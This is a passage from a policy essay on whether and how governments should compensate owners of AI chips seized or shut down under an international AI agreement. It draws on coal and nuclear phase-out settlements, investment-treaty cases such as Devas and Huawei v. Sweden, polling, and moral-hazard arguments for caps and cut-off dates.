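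Vattenfall therefore got about 30% of what it had reportedly asked for, but still far more than the others. There is little sign that its treaty claim got it a better price, although the other three are German companies and could not sue their own government under a treaty. Germany paid the same rate, €33.22 per megawatt-hour, for all the output that operators could no longer produce. Vattenfall had more of this output because it had no other German reactors in which to use its allowances, which the Federal Constitutional Court had already ruled unfair. The treaty claim may still have made Germany keener to settle.

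RWE and Uniper filed treaty claims over the Dutch coal ban in 2021, alongside their cases in the Dutch courts. RWE wanted €1.4 billion. The Netherlands asked German courts to declare the arbitrations inadmissible, because EU law doesn't let investors from one EU country take another EU country to this kind of arbitration. Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed in July 2023, and RWE withdrew its claim, as SOMO's *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands* explains. The tribunal refused to make RWE pay the Dutch government's costs because it thought that would be inequitable (LexisNexis' *RWE’s €1.4bn ICSID ECT claim against the Netherlands discontinued* (2024)). Uniper had already dropped its claim, as the German government required when it rescued the company in 2022.

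In 2016 Alberta promised three Canadian power companies CAD 1.36 billion over 14 years, based on book value, to stop burning coal in six generating units by the end of 2030. The American company Westmoreland, whose mines supplied some of those units, got nothing, according to ICSID's *Westmoreland Coal Company v. Government of Canada* (2024). Westmoreland argued that Canada had discriminated against it by not compensating it.

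No tribunal considered that argument on its merits. Westmoreland was already bankrupt when it claimed at least CAD 470 million in 2018, and the following year its lenders took over the mines through a new company. Westmoreland withdrew its claim and the new company filed its own. A tribunal dismissed the new company's claim in 2022 because the company had not been a protected investor when Alberta acted. Westmoreland then filed another claim, which a different tribunal dismissed in December 2024 because Westmoreland had filed too late and no longer had a qualifying investment, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. The tribunal also ordered Westmoreland to pay about CAD 1.5 million of Canada's legal costs.

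| Claimant | Amount sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall (Germany) | About €4.7 billion | Settled for €1.425 billion |
| RWE (Netherlands) | €1.4 billion | Withdrawn after German court rulings |
| Uniper (Netherlands) | Not published | Withdrawn after a state rescue |
| Westmoreland (Canada), 2018 | At least CAD 470 million | Withdrawn |
| Westmoreland's lenders' company (Canada), 2019 | Not given | Dismissed on jurisdiction |
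| Westmoreland (Canada), 2022 | Not specified | Dismissed on jurisdiction |

This record does not show that phase-outs are safe from treaty claims. RWE lost its forum, and Westmoreland no longer had standing once it lost its mines. Neither result is much of a guide to how a solvent company from outside the EU would fare if it filed on time. In solar power, where tribunals did reach the merits, investors have won more than twenty awards against Spain after it cut subsidies it had guaranteed. Those awards again suggest that owners do best when a government has made them a specific promise.

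### Which chip owners have a treaty?

Vattenfall, RWE and Uniper all relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1990s agreement protecting foreign investment in energy across about 50 countries. Germany left it in 2023, and the Netherlands and the EU left in 2025, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. No similar treaty exists for computing. A data centre's own gas turbines might count as an energy investment, but its chips would not.

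Chip owners would have to use bilateral treaties or trade agreements, and these leave large gaps:

| Owner from | Chips in | Could the owner bring a treaty claim? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China | No |
| United States | UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar | No |
| United States | Bahrain or Oman | Yes |
| United States | Canada, Japan or the UK | No |
| United States | South Korea or Singapore | Yes |
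| China | United States | No |
| China | UAE or Saudi Arabia | Perhaps, but the treaties are old and narrow |
| China | Malaysia or Singapore | Yes |
| Singapore | Indonesia | Yes |

The gaps in treaty coverage matter because five American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing capacity. They can't bring a treaty claim against their own government over chips in the United States, and they have no direct treaty claim in the three Gulf states with the largest data-centre plans.

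The table lists Canada as a "no" because the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended most claims by American and Canadian investors against each other's governments. For a few years it still allowed claims about older investments. TC Energy, a Canadian pipeline company, used that provision to seek $15 billion after President Biden revoked its permit for the Keystone XL pipeline in January 2021. It lost because the revocation came after NAFTA had ended (Johnson 2024, *TC Energy Loses its Keystone XL Claim Against US*). So an investment made while a treaty was in force may have no protection against a measure taken after the treaty ended.

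A treaty isn't always enough. Many of China's older treaties let investors arbitrate only the amount of compensation for an expropriation, and tribunals disagree about which claims this allows. UNCTAD's *China*, a list of cases from the UN's trade and development agency, shows that a tribunal declined jurisdiction over a claim by two Singaporean mining companies under a 1985 treaty. Another tribunal ruled for a British investor under a 1986 treaty with a similar limit.

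An owner whose home country has no investment treaty with the host country can sometimes claim through a company in a country that does. Suppose an American developer's chips are in Indonesia and a special-purpose company in Singapore holds title to them. The United States has no investment treaty with Indonesia, but Singapore does. The Singaporean company could claim unless the treaty, like many modern ones, lets Indonesia exclude companies that do no real business in Singapore. The lenders might be able to claim separately, because many treaties count loans as investments.

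A claim can also fail because the owner restructured too late. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary shortly before Australia required plain cigarette packets, then sued under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of process because the company had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute. A chip owner that moved its registration to Singapore after governments announced an AI agreement would probably fail for the same reason, though one that moved today might not.

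Two investors in the same project can get different results. In a dispute with Poland, the Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* left the award in force for a Swiss investor, although EU law had made it invalid for the investors from EU countries. Westmoreland's bankruptcy is also a warning for chip owners, who borrow heavily. If lenders take over a cluster after a government restricts it, the new owner may have no claim because it did not own the cluster when the restriction began, and the old owner may no longer have an investment to claim for.

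### Who decides what security requires?

A security exception is a treaty clause that permits measures to protect a state's essential security. Its wording largely settles who makes that judgment:

| Wording | Who judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the state "considers necessary" | Mostly the state | United States–South Korea |
| Measures "necessary" for security | The tribunal | United States–Argentina |
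| Action "directed to" protecting security | The tribunal, but more leniently | India–Mauritius |
| No exception | The tribunal, under general international law | China–Sweden |

Under the "considers necessary" wording, a tribunal can usually ask only whether the state acted in good faith. A footnote in the US–Korean trade agreement goes further and requires tribunals to find that the exception applies whenever a state invokes it. If the US government took a Korean company's chips, the company could file a claim, but the government could almost certainly defeat it by invoking the exception.

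When a tribunal makes the judgment itself, the result is hard to predict. Argentina froze gas tariffs during its financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, and foreign gas companies sued under its treaty with the United States. In 2005 one tribunal rejected Argentina's security defence and awarded the company CMS $133 million. The next year, another tribunal excused Argentina for about 17 months of the same crisis. *Huawei Strikes Back* (Du, 2022) counts at least sixteen investment cases involving national security, ten of them against Argentina, and notes that tribunals have interpreted even identical provisions inconsistently. Tribunals don't have to follow each other's decisions, and there is no appeal court to reconcile them.

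### Two tribunals on one cancelled satellite deal

India's dispute with the investors in Devas, a satellite company in Bangalore, is a more useful precedent for chips than the Argentine cases because the government wanted the asset partly for its own use. In 2005 Devas signed a contract to lease capacity on two Indian government satellites, which gave it access to valuable radio spectrum. In 2011 the Indian cabinet's security committee cancelled the contract, saying the armed forces and other public services needed the spectrum.

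Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued under India's treaty with Mauritius. In 2016, a majority of the tribunal decided that 60% of the spectrum was for military and paramilitary needs, so India owed nothing for it. The majority also found that India had expropriated the other 40%, which was for other public uses. The tribunal later awarded the shareholders about $111 million.

Deutsche Telekom, which also held shares in Devas, sued under India's treaty with Germany, which permits measures for essential security only "to the extent necessary". In 2017 the tribunal rejected India's defence entirely because India had not shown that meeting its military needs required cancelling the contract. The tribunal later awarded Deutsche Telekom about $93 million.

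Suppose a government seized 100,000 B200s worth $4.74 billion, citing an AI agreement, then locked up 60% of them and gave the rest to its universities. Under the Mauritian tribunal's approach, it would owe about $1.9 billion for the 40% it put to civilian use. Under the German tribunal's approach, it might owe the full amount if inspections would have dealt with the danger. A government that wants to defend a seizure on security grounds should therefore not benefit from the chips it takes.

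The investors have had much more trouble collecting. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that Devas had been set up for fraud, and India has fought enforcement in several countries.

### Huawei v. Sweden

In October 2020, Sweden's telecoms regulator barred companies that won 5G spectrum from installing Huawei or ZTE products in the central parts of those networks. Operators that wanted to use existing equipment for 5G had to remove the two companies' products by 1 January 2025. A Stockholm court upheld the ban in 2021, according to JURIST's *Sweden court upholds 5G sales ban against Chinese telecom giant Huawei* (2021).

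Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) alleges unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation by Sweden. Huawei says customers cancelled orders and Sweden relied on "vague and unsubstantiated" security concerns. It is claiming SEK 5.2 billion (about $569 million). Its position is closer to Nvidia's than to a data-centre owner's, because it lost sales and future business, while the operators owned most of the equipment.

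The China–Sweden treaty dates from 1982, and the two countries amended it in 2004 to let investors go to arbitration. The treaty has no security exception, so if Huawei proves a breach, Sweden may have to rely on the general defence of necessity. That defence is hard to establish because Sweden would have to show that the ban was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Even so, Du expected Huawei to face an "uphill battle" because it must first prove that the ban broke the treaty.

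Sweden asked the tribunal to rule on Sweden's preliminary objections before the merits, as Canada had done in the Westmoreland case. The tribunal refused because the objections were too closely tied to the merits (Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023)). It let the European Commission explain EU rules on 5G security, but not how much freedom EU law gives member states on security. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024), the tribunal must apply international law, including the treaty, to decide how far to defer to Sweden.

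The tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) gave the two sides until June 2025 to file their last submissions on costs. UNCTAD lists the case as pending, and no award had become public by early December 2026, nearly five years after Huawei filed. The tribunal's president, Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, also presided when Deutsche Telekom won its case and when Westmoreland lost in 2024, but the treaties and facts in those cases were different.

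National courts can be quicker. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, because the removal went beyond what the rules required (Xu 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*).

### What governments could agree beforehand

Governments negotiating an AI agreement could deal with treaty claims most simply by including a mutual waiver, under which members agree that nobody can use their investment treaties to challenge measures the agreement requires. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, already lets its members block investors' claims over tobacco controls. In 2020, 23 EU countries agreed to end the investment treaties between them, including the clauses that would have protected existing investors for years afterwards.

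A waiver binds only the countries that sign it. If Indonesia joined an AI agreement and Singapore did not, Singaporean chip owners could still sue Indonesia. The waiver would also give owners a reason to register in non-member countries, so it would need a rule against recent restructuring. It would have no effect between the United States and China, which have no investment treaty with each other.

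Taking away claims without offering anything in return would be harsh on owners who had relied on a treaty, so a waiver should come with a claims procedure that gives foreign and domestic owners the same price formula and deadlines. The UN commission that compensated victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is a model for handling large numbers of claims. It received about 2.7 million claims and paid $52.4 billion from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. It gave priority to individuals and paid many of them fixed sums, which avoided millions of separate valuations. A fixed price for each chip model could work the same way for universities and start-ups.

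Owners of large chip fleets would probably want judges to decide their claims. In 1981 Iran and the United States created a claims tribunal in The Hague as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. Each country appoints three of its nine members. The United States suspended related lawsuits in its own courts, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Claimants had only until January 1982 to file. In 1990 the two governments settled more than 2,000 small American claims as a group for $105 million.

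American claimants did well mainly because the money to pay them was already set aside. The deal put $1 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account for paying awards, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. A tribunal for chip owners would have no such assets to draw on, so members would have to pay in before the first order to surrender chips. They would also have to pay in much more, because a single cluster of 100,000 B200s could be worth nearly five times the original account. The tribunal would have to work much faster too, because Americans with small claims waited about eight years for their settlement, which is longer than a chip's usual accounting life.

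### Reducing the risk of losing

Equal treatment is the most useful principle to take from the energy disputes, and it matters even more for chips. Canada could have argued that it was reasonable to pay the owner of one and not the other because a coal mine and a power station are different businesses. A government would find it much harder to justify paying different prices for identical chips in neighbouring buildings. Excluding hyperscalers from a compensation fund also carries some risk of a discrimination claim, because they are all American. Any exclusion should be based on company size and apply to domestic companies too.

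Governments should also write down their reasons before they act. The Indian cases depended on how much of the spectrum the armed forces needed, and Huawei complains that Sweden never substantiated its concerns. For chips, governments should record why they chose the threshold and why inspections alone would not be enough. An international agreement would help. Huawei points out that other EU countries protected their networks with milder measures, but a chip owner could not make that argument about other parties to the agreement if they all followed the same rules.

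Early settlement makes more sense for chips than it did for reactors, because a five-year case lasts for most of a chip's accounting life. But a government must settle with everyone who could sue. The Mauritian shareholders and Deutsche Telekom claimed separately over one contract with a state company, and Devas itself won $562 million against that company in a third arbitration. If Indonesia agreed to pay the Singaporean company for its chips, it should first require the company's shareholders and lenders to give up their own claims.

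The grounds on which the Dutch and Canadian governments escaped their coal claims are much less likely to apply again. The Netherlands relied on EU law, and Canada benefited from Westmoreland's bankruptcy. Neither would help Indonesia against a solvent company from Singapore, so a tribunal hearing that claim could well have to decide whether a phase-out breaks a treaty.

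## Would paying owners win support or lose it?

Courts and tribunals can set the minimum a government must pay, but Germany paid its lignite companies more than a court would probably have awarded, partly because it wanted their cooperation. A government could try to buy chip owners' cooperation the same way, but the politics would be much harder. Most of Germany's coal money went to regions about to lose jobs. Payments for chips would go mainly to some of the world's richest companies, at a time when most Americans think AI is bad for society.

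### What coal payments seem to have bought

The broadest evidence comes from Nacke and colleagues. They searched laws, budgets and official plans in 43 countries that had promised to end coal power by a set date, looking for policies that promised public money to the companies, workers and regions affected. They found such policies in 23 of the 43, and in South Africa, which had no end date. They could put a figure on 21 of these 24 policies.

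Five countries (Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam, Poland and South Korea) account for $191 billion of the $209 billion total. About $107 billion of the total would come from partnerships in which rich countries help Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa give up coal, but donors had committed only $25 billion. The partnerships don't specify who will get what. Of the remaining money, about $66 billion goes to regional development, $23 billion to coal-mining and power companies, and only $6 billion to unemployment support and retraining. So plant and mine owners get less than a quarter of the money whose destination is known.

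Nacke and colleagues measured the ambition of each pledge by estimating how much carbon dioxide it would avoid, compared with letting plants run to the usual retirement age. Across 39 countries, this estimate predicted compensation better than anything else they tested, including the size of the coal industry and national wealth. Governments promised about $37.50 per tonne avoided, close to recent EU carbon prices. Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge had a compensation policy.

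The paper's title calls compensation "necessary", but this correlation can't show that, since ambitious countries also have larger losses to compensate. The sample contains only countries that made a pledge, so it can't show whether others failed to make one because they refused to pay.

A better test follows the same places before and after a payment. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino did this for Spain, where unions agreed with the government in 2018 to accept coal mine closures in return for early retirement, retraining and local investment. The governing Socialists then gained about two percentage points of the vote in mining towns, relative to similar towns elsewhere. This is good evidence that money can win support, but the money was for workers and their towns.

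Nacke and colleagues also found that no country spent more than 0.1% of its GDP a year on compensation from its own budget. For the United States, that would be roughly $30 billion a year. At mid-2025 prices, the computing capacity of the five US hyperscalers would cost about $440 billion, so buying it all at that rate would take about 15 years, and the chips would be obsolete long before then.

### Germany bargained and Britain didn't

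*Balancing cost and justice concerns in the energy transition* (Bang, Rosendahl and Böhringer, 2022) uses interviews with 27 experts to compare how Germany and Britain gave up coal. In 2018 the German government appointed a commission of business associations, unions, environmental groups and regional politicians. After eight months, the commission recommended ending coal power by 2038 and spending at least €40 billion on the people and places affected. Environmental groups thought 2038 was far too late but accepted it as a compromise. Officials worried about eastern Germany, where many people still resented the job losses that followed reunification and the far right was growing.

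The power companies told the commission that they wanted to know what their industry would look like without coal. They also received compensation, one of the most controversial parts of the deal. Bang and colleagues conclude that established interests largely got their way on the end date, the order of closures and the compensation.

Britain pushed out coal by charging power plants for carbon from 2013, on top of the EU's carbon price. EU limits on air pollution also forced owners to choose between expensive upgrades and closure. Coal's share of electricity fell from 40% in 2012 to 5% in 2018. In 2015 the government announced that coal power would end by 2025 and offered owners no compensation. Few people defended coal, because the utilities had already moved into gas and renewables and mining jobs had fallen from 239,000 in 1980 to about 1,000. The last coal plant closed in September 2024.

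Britain finished phasing out coal power 14 years before Germany's original deadline, without paying owners. This suggests that governments can avoid paying when owners can invest elsewhere and market prices have already caused most of their losses. Germany's payments may still have been worthwhile, because its coal industry had more than 20,000 jobs and was still a political force.

The main criticism of the German payments is that some went to plants that were already losing money. Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg won a payment in the first hard-coal auction when it was only five years old, and by then Vattenfall no longer considered it profitable. If an owner would have closed a plant anyway, the government gets very little for its money.

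The usual argument for paying owners is that it brings agreement and certainty. *To end King Coal's reign, must his loyal subjects get paid?* (Vowles, 2020) describes a paper in which 13 energy experts advised governments to be ready to pay plant operators billions. One of them, Benjamin Sovacool, conceded that paying big polluters "may sound unpalatable" but thought it would make the transition faster and more legitimate. The experts also wanted governments to end coal subsidies at once and consider extra carbon charges. Both steps would lower a plant's value before the government had to pay for it.

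This reply is more convincing about the money paid to regions than about the money paid to owners. The certainty didn't last long either. By the end of 2021 a new German government had promised to aim for 2030, which meant bargaining again.

### Who would defend the chip owners?

A data centre that costs several billion dollars may have only about a hundred permanent staff. Construction employs many more people, who would lose work if an agreement stopped it, but a payment for chips wouldn't reach them.

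Local governments are divided. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them. But the few states that have worked out their returns lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they spend on sales-tax exemptions for data centres, according to AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*. AI Now campaigns against the industry's subsidies, so it has a reason to highlight such figures.

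The closest equivalent to the residents of a coal region may be people with savings in the stock market. Seven technology companies make up 35% of the US market, and pension funds and life insurers also finance data centres (Ramzanali 2026, *After the AI Crash*). Millions of savers would therefore lose money if an agreement caused AI shares to crash. But compensating owners for their hardware would do little for these savers, because share prices depend much more on expected profits than on the chips' resale value.

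Hyperscalers would also make unconvincing victims. Ramzanali puts their planned 2026 investment at about $700 billion. At that rate, they spend $4.74 billion, the value of the 100,000 B200s in earlier examples, in about two and a half days.

Public opinion has turned against the AI industry. In an October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the country, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Poll results depend heavily on wording, but Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In one of them, by Pew, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

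People's objections are often local. In March 2026, 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Distrust of the companies is broader. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters now see Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government, up from 35% in 2019.

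Public support for making AI companies pay could help a government restrict chips but make it harder to compensate their owners. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the most popular of seven policies was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a payment to every American, which 39.9% chose. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) found strong support for making AI companies pay for the disruption they cause, even after people had read arguments against it. The CSAIP survey was unusually large, but CSAIP develops such policies itself.

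No published poll appears to have asked whether chip owners should be compensated if the law stops them from using their chips. The answer would depend on how the question was worded. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) told voters that data centres raise energy bills, pollute and use billions in public money before asking whether Big Tech or taxpayers should pay for them. A pollster could get very different answers by asking about "a payout for Google" rather than "refunds for universities".

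### A bailout and a compensation payment

The public debate so far is about bailouts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal "backstop" to help AI companies finance their spending. She withdrew the remark the same day, saying the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Sam Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025).

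Opponents of a rescue were not reassured. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House within two weeks to ask about its plans, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). In August 2026, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. When Nvidia's shares fell in November, campaigners again urged lawmakers to rule out a rescue, Common Dreams (2026) reported under the headline "Not One Dollar".

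The most specific proposal is a draft House resolution by Democrat Greg Casar (2026). It opposes federal money, loans or guarantees to rescue "insolvent" AI companies or their lenders, and calls for ordinary bankruptcy instead. The resolution would be nonbinding, but Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats control the House, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026).

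Compensating owners for chips that were earning money until the government ordered them shut off differs from a bailout, which rescues a company whose investments have failed, usually so that it can keep operating. Casar's resolution would not literally cover paying a solvent Google for chips it must surrender. But voters may not care about the difference, and opponents of the payment would have a strong incentive to call it a bailout.

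A single payment could be part compensation and part bailout. If an agreement came during a slump, a fleet with a book value of $3.33 billion might sell for only $2 billion. If the government paid book value, $1.33 billion of the payment would cover losses that the market caused, and critics would be right to call that part a bailout. Paying the market value from just before the agreement became public would avoid this. It would cost more in a boom, but the government could at least show that it had paid only for what it took.

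### Why full compensation can encourage risky investment

Casar's draft also complains that past rescues encouraged excessive risk-taking. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the losses. It applies to compensation as well as bailouts. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that owners who expect full compensation invest too much in property that the government is likely to take, because they ignore the chance that their investment will go to waste.

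Suppose a company is considering a $4 billion cluster built for training. The cluster will bring in $5 billion if no agreement comes, and only $1 billion from permitted work if one does. The company thinks an agreement has a 40% chance. Without compensation, the cluster is worth 60% of $5 billion plus 40% of $1 billion, or $3.4 billion, so the company shouldn't build it. A promise of compensation changes the decision:

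| Share of the $4 billion loss that the government pays | Expected value to the company | Does the company build? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 billion | No |
| A quarter | $3.8 billion | No |
| Half | $4.2 billion | Yes |
| All | $5 billion | Yes |

With full compensation, the company makes $1 billion on average, but taxpayers pay $1.6 billion on average. Together they lose an average of $600 million, before counting any danger from the extra training. The company will build if the government promises to cover more than 37.5% of the loss.

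The moral hazard depends on how likely an agreement is. If the company puts the chance at 5%, the cluster is worth $4.8 billion without compensation, and the company builds it either way. It would therefore matter little while an agreement seems remote and much more once governments start negotiating.

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, saw no general reason to compensate a company for a change in the law when it gets nothing if its customers change their minds. Investors can spread their money across many companies, so they don't need the government to insure them. This argument applies much better to hyperscalers, whose shareholders are mostly diversified, than to a start-up that put everything into one cluster.

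Blume and colleagues recognised a gap in the argument, which is that a government that doesn't have to pay may ignore the costs it imposes and restrict too much. Compensation makes it consider those costs, so the best rule depends on whether governments or investors are more likely to behave badly.

Investors may expect payment even when no law promises it. In March 2015 the German government proposed a levy that would have made many old lignite plants unprofitable. After protests, it switched to paying owners to move some plants into a reserve before closing them. Sen and von Schickfus (2020), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, studied how utilities' share prices reacted. The proposed levy had little effect, but prices fell when it emerged that EU state aid rules might prevent the payments. This suggests that investors had expected compensation. However, the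 evidence comes from a few companies and a few dates, and some investors may have thought the levy would never pass.

If chip investors think the same way, a government can't prevent moral hazard by saying nothing about compensation. The largest companies can assume that it would never dare to ruin them. Publishing a rule that promises them a modest sum could encourage less risk-taking than saying nothing.

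### What owners can do if nobody pays them

Refusing to pay also has a drawback, because it gives owners a reason to fight a shutdown order. At November 2026 rents, a fleet of 100,000 B200s would bring in about $4 billion a year after running costs, or roughly $77 million a week. If the government ordered the chips switched off, the owner could spend $50 million on lawyers and lobbyists and still come out ahead if they delayed the order by a single week. AI investors already spend money on politics. The Star reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections by March.

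Small owners can't afford that kind of campaign, but they can hide their chips. Paying a university $2 million could therefore do more for the agreement than paying Microsoft the same amount.

Payment may also buy less cooperation from AI developers than it did from power companies. RWE could build wind farms after it gave up lignite, but a developer that must stop training loses its main business. Paying it the market price of its chips is unlikely to win its support.

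Resistance comes mainly from owners of chips already in use, while moral hazard affects chips that nobody has bought yet. This makes it easier to address both, because a government can pay for the installed chips and announce that it won't pay for later ones.

### Does creating the danger weaken the claim?

Even a payment that works may be unfair. The leaders of several AI companies have warned that AI could be catastrophic while racing to build it. A taxpayer could reasonably ask why such a company should get money for stopping. Sovacool faced the same question about coal companies and gave the mostly practical answer that paying them gets the plants closed sooner.

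Some owners are more responsible for the risk than others. A developer that trains the most capable models chose to create it. A cloud company that rents out chips helped, though it may not have known what its customers were training. A university that used 64 chips to study proteins did not contribute to it. A rule that denied compensation to "AI companies" would treat all three alike and would be hardest on the university, which has the least money.

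Separating owners by blame would be slow, because officials would have to examine years of training records and argue about which runs were dangerous. Paying every owner the ordinary market price for their chips, and nothing for profits expected from banned models, avoids this because nobody needs to judge the owners' motives.

The case for paying owners is that they bear a cost for everyone's safety. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said the Constitution stops the government from making a few people bear burdens that the whole public should fairly share. Stopping a dangerous training run protects people who own no chips, including people in other countries, so it seems wrong for a small cloud company to bear the whole cost.

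This argument is weaker for the largest companies. They made money from the boom while the public carried much of the risk, and their owners will also be safer if the agreement works. *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (Michelman, 1967) suggests weighing the cost of paying against the harm from not paying, including the losers' anger and others' fear that they will be next. That harm is large compared with the cost when a start-up faces bankruptcy, but Google's shareholders could absorb a loss that would force most universities to close.

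Fear of AI could increase or reduce support for paying owners. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People that worried might accept a large payment if it ended the danger quickly, but they might also be furious at rewarding those who created it.

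### Caps, cut-off dates and priority

A cap can direct most of the help to small owners. Suppose a government that bans large training runs or orders chips switched off pays the full loss up to $10 million, half of the next $990 million and nothing above that. If the owners can no longer use their chips at all, they would receive:

| Owner | Loss | Payment | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with 64 H100s | $2 million | $2 million | 100% |
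| Cloud company with 2,000 B200s | $95 million | $52 million | 55% |
| Company with 100,000 B200s | $4.74 billion | $505 million | 11% |

The cap also limits moral hazard, since a company considering another large cluster knows it would bear most of the loss. But the cloud company might still fail. If it owed $50 million on its chips, its lenders would take nearly all the payment. The largest company could get around the cap by dividing its fleet among nearly 500 subsidiaries, each with chips worth less than $10 million, so the law would have to combine all holdings under the same ultimate owner.

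In the United States, the government could not cap what it pays for a compulsory purchase, because it has to pay hyperscalers the full market price, however unpopular that is.

A cut-off date is better at preventing moral hazard. In the earlier example, a company that learns today that new clusters won't qualify goes back to an expected value of $3.4 billion and doesn't build. The government could set the date long before it has an agreement by announcing that anyone who buys training hardware from now on does so at their own risk. In Germany, a ministry's notice was enough to end the protection of nuclear investments.

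It would be hard to convince investors that the government won't fully compensate owners who buy chips after a cutoff date, because governments often promise never to rescue an industry and then do so when the alternative looks worse. A statute would be more credible than a speech, and a modest payment to later buyers might be more credible than none, because the government would be under less pressure to break its word. An early cutoff would also discourage some harmless investment, since companies use the same chips for training and inference. Paying later buyers only for the permitted uses they lose would reduce that problem.

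Paying universities and small companies first would cost much less than paying them more. They could get their money within weeks, while hyperscalers waited for a full valuation. This would help the owners whom a delay would hurt most, and the first news reports would feature the most sympathetic recipients. The coal precedents also support setting money aside for construction workers and for counties that depend on data-centre taxes, because these groups are more likely than Amazon to change a local politician's vote.

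Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies but says any relief should give the public something in return, such as company shares. He also proposes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud. A government that bought chips under an agreement could similarly keep them in a declared facility and offer researchers time on them for permitted work. Taxpayers would get computing capacity for their money, but the government would find it harder to claim it had taken the chips purely for security.

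The source of the money may matter as much as the amount. Taxes on AI companies are more popular than most other responses to AI, so paying owners from a levy on permitted computing would probably be easier to defend than paying them from general taxation. Politicians could then truthfully say that the industry was compensating its own losers, unless the government had also guaranteed the bonds.
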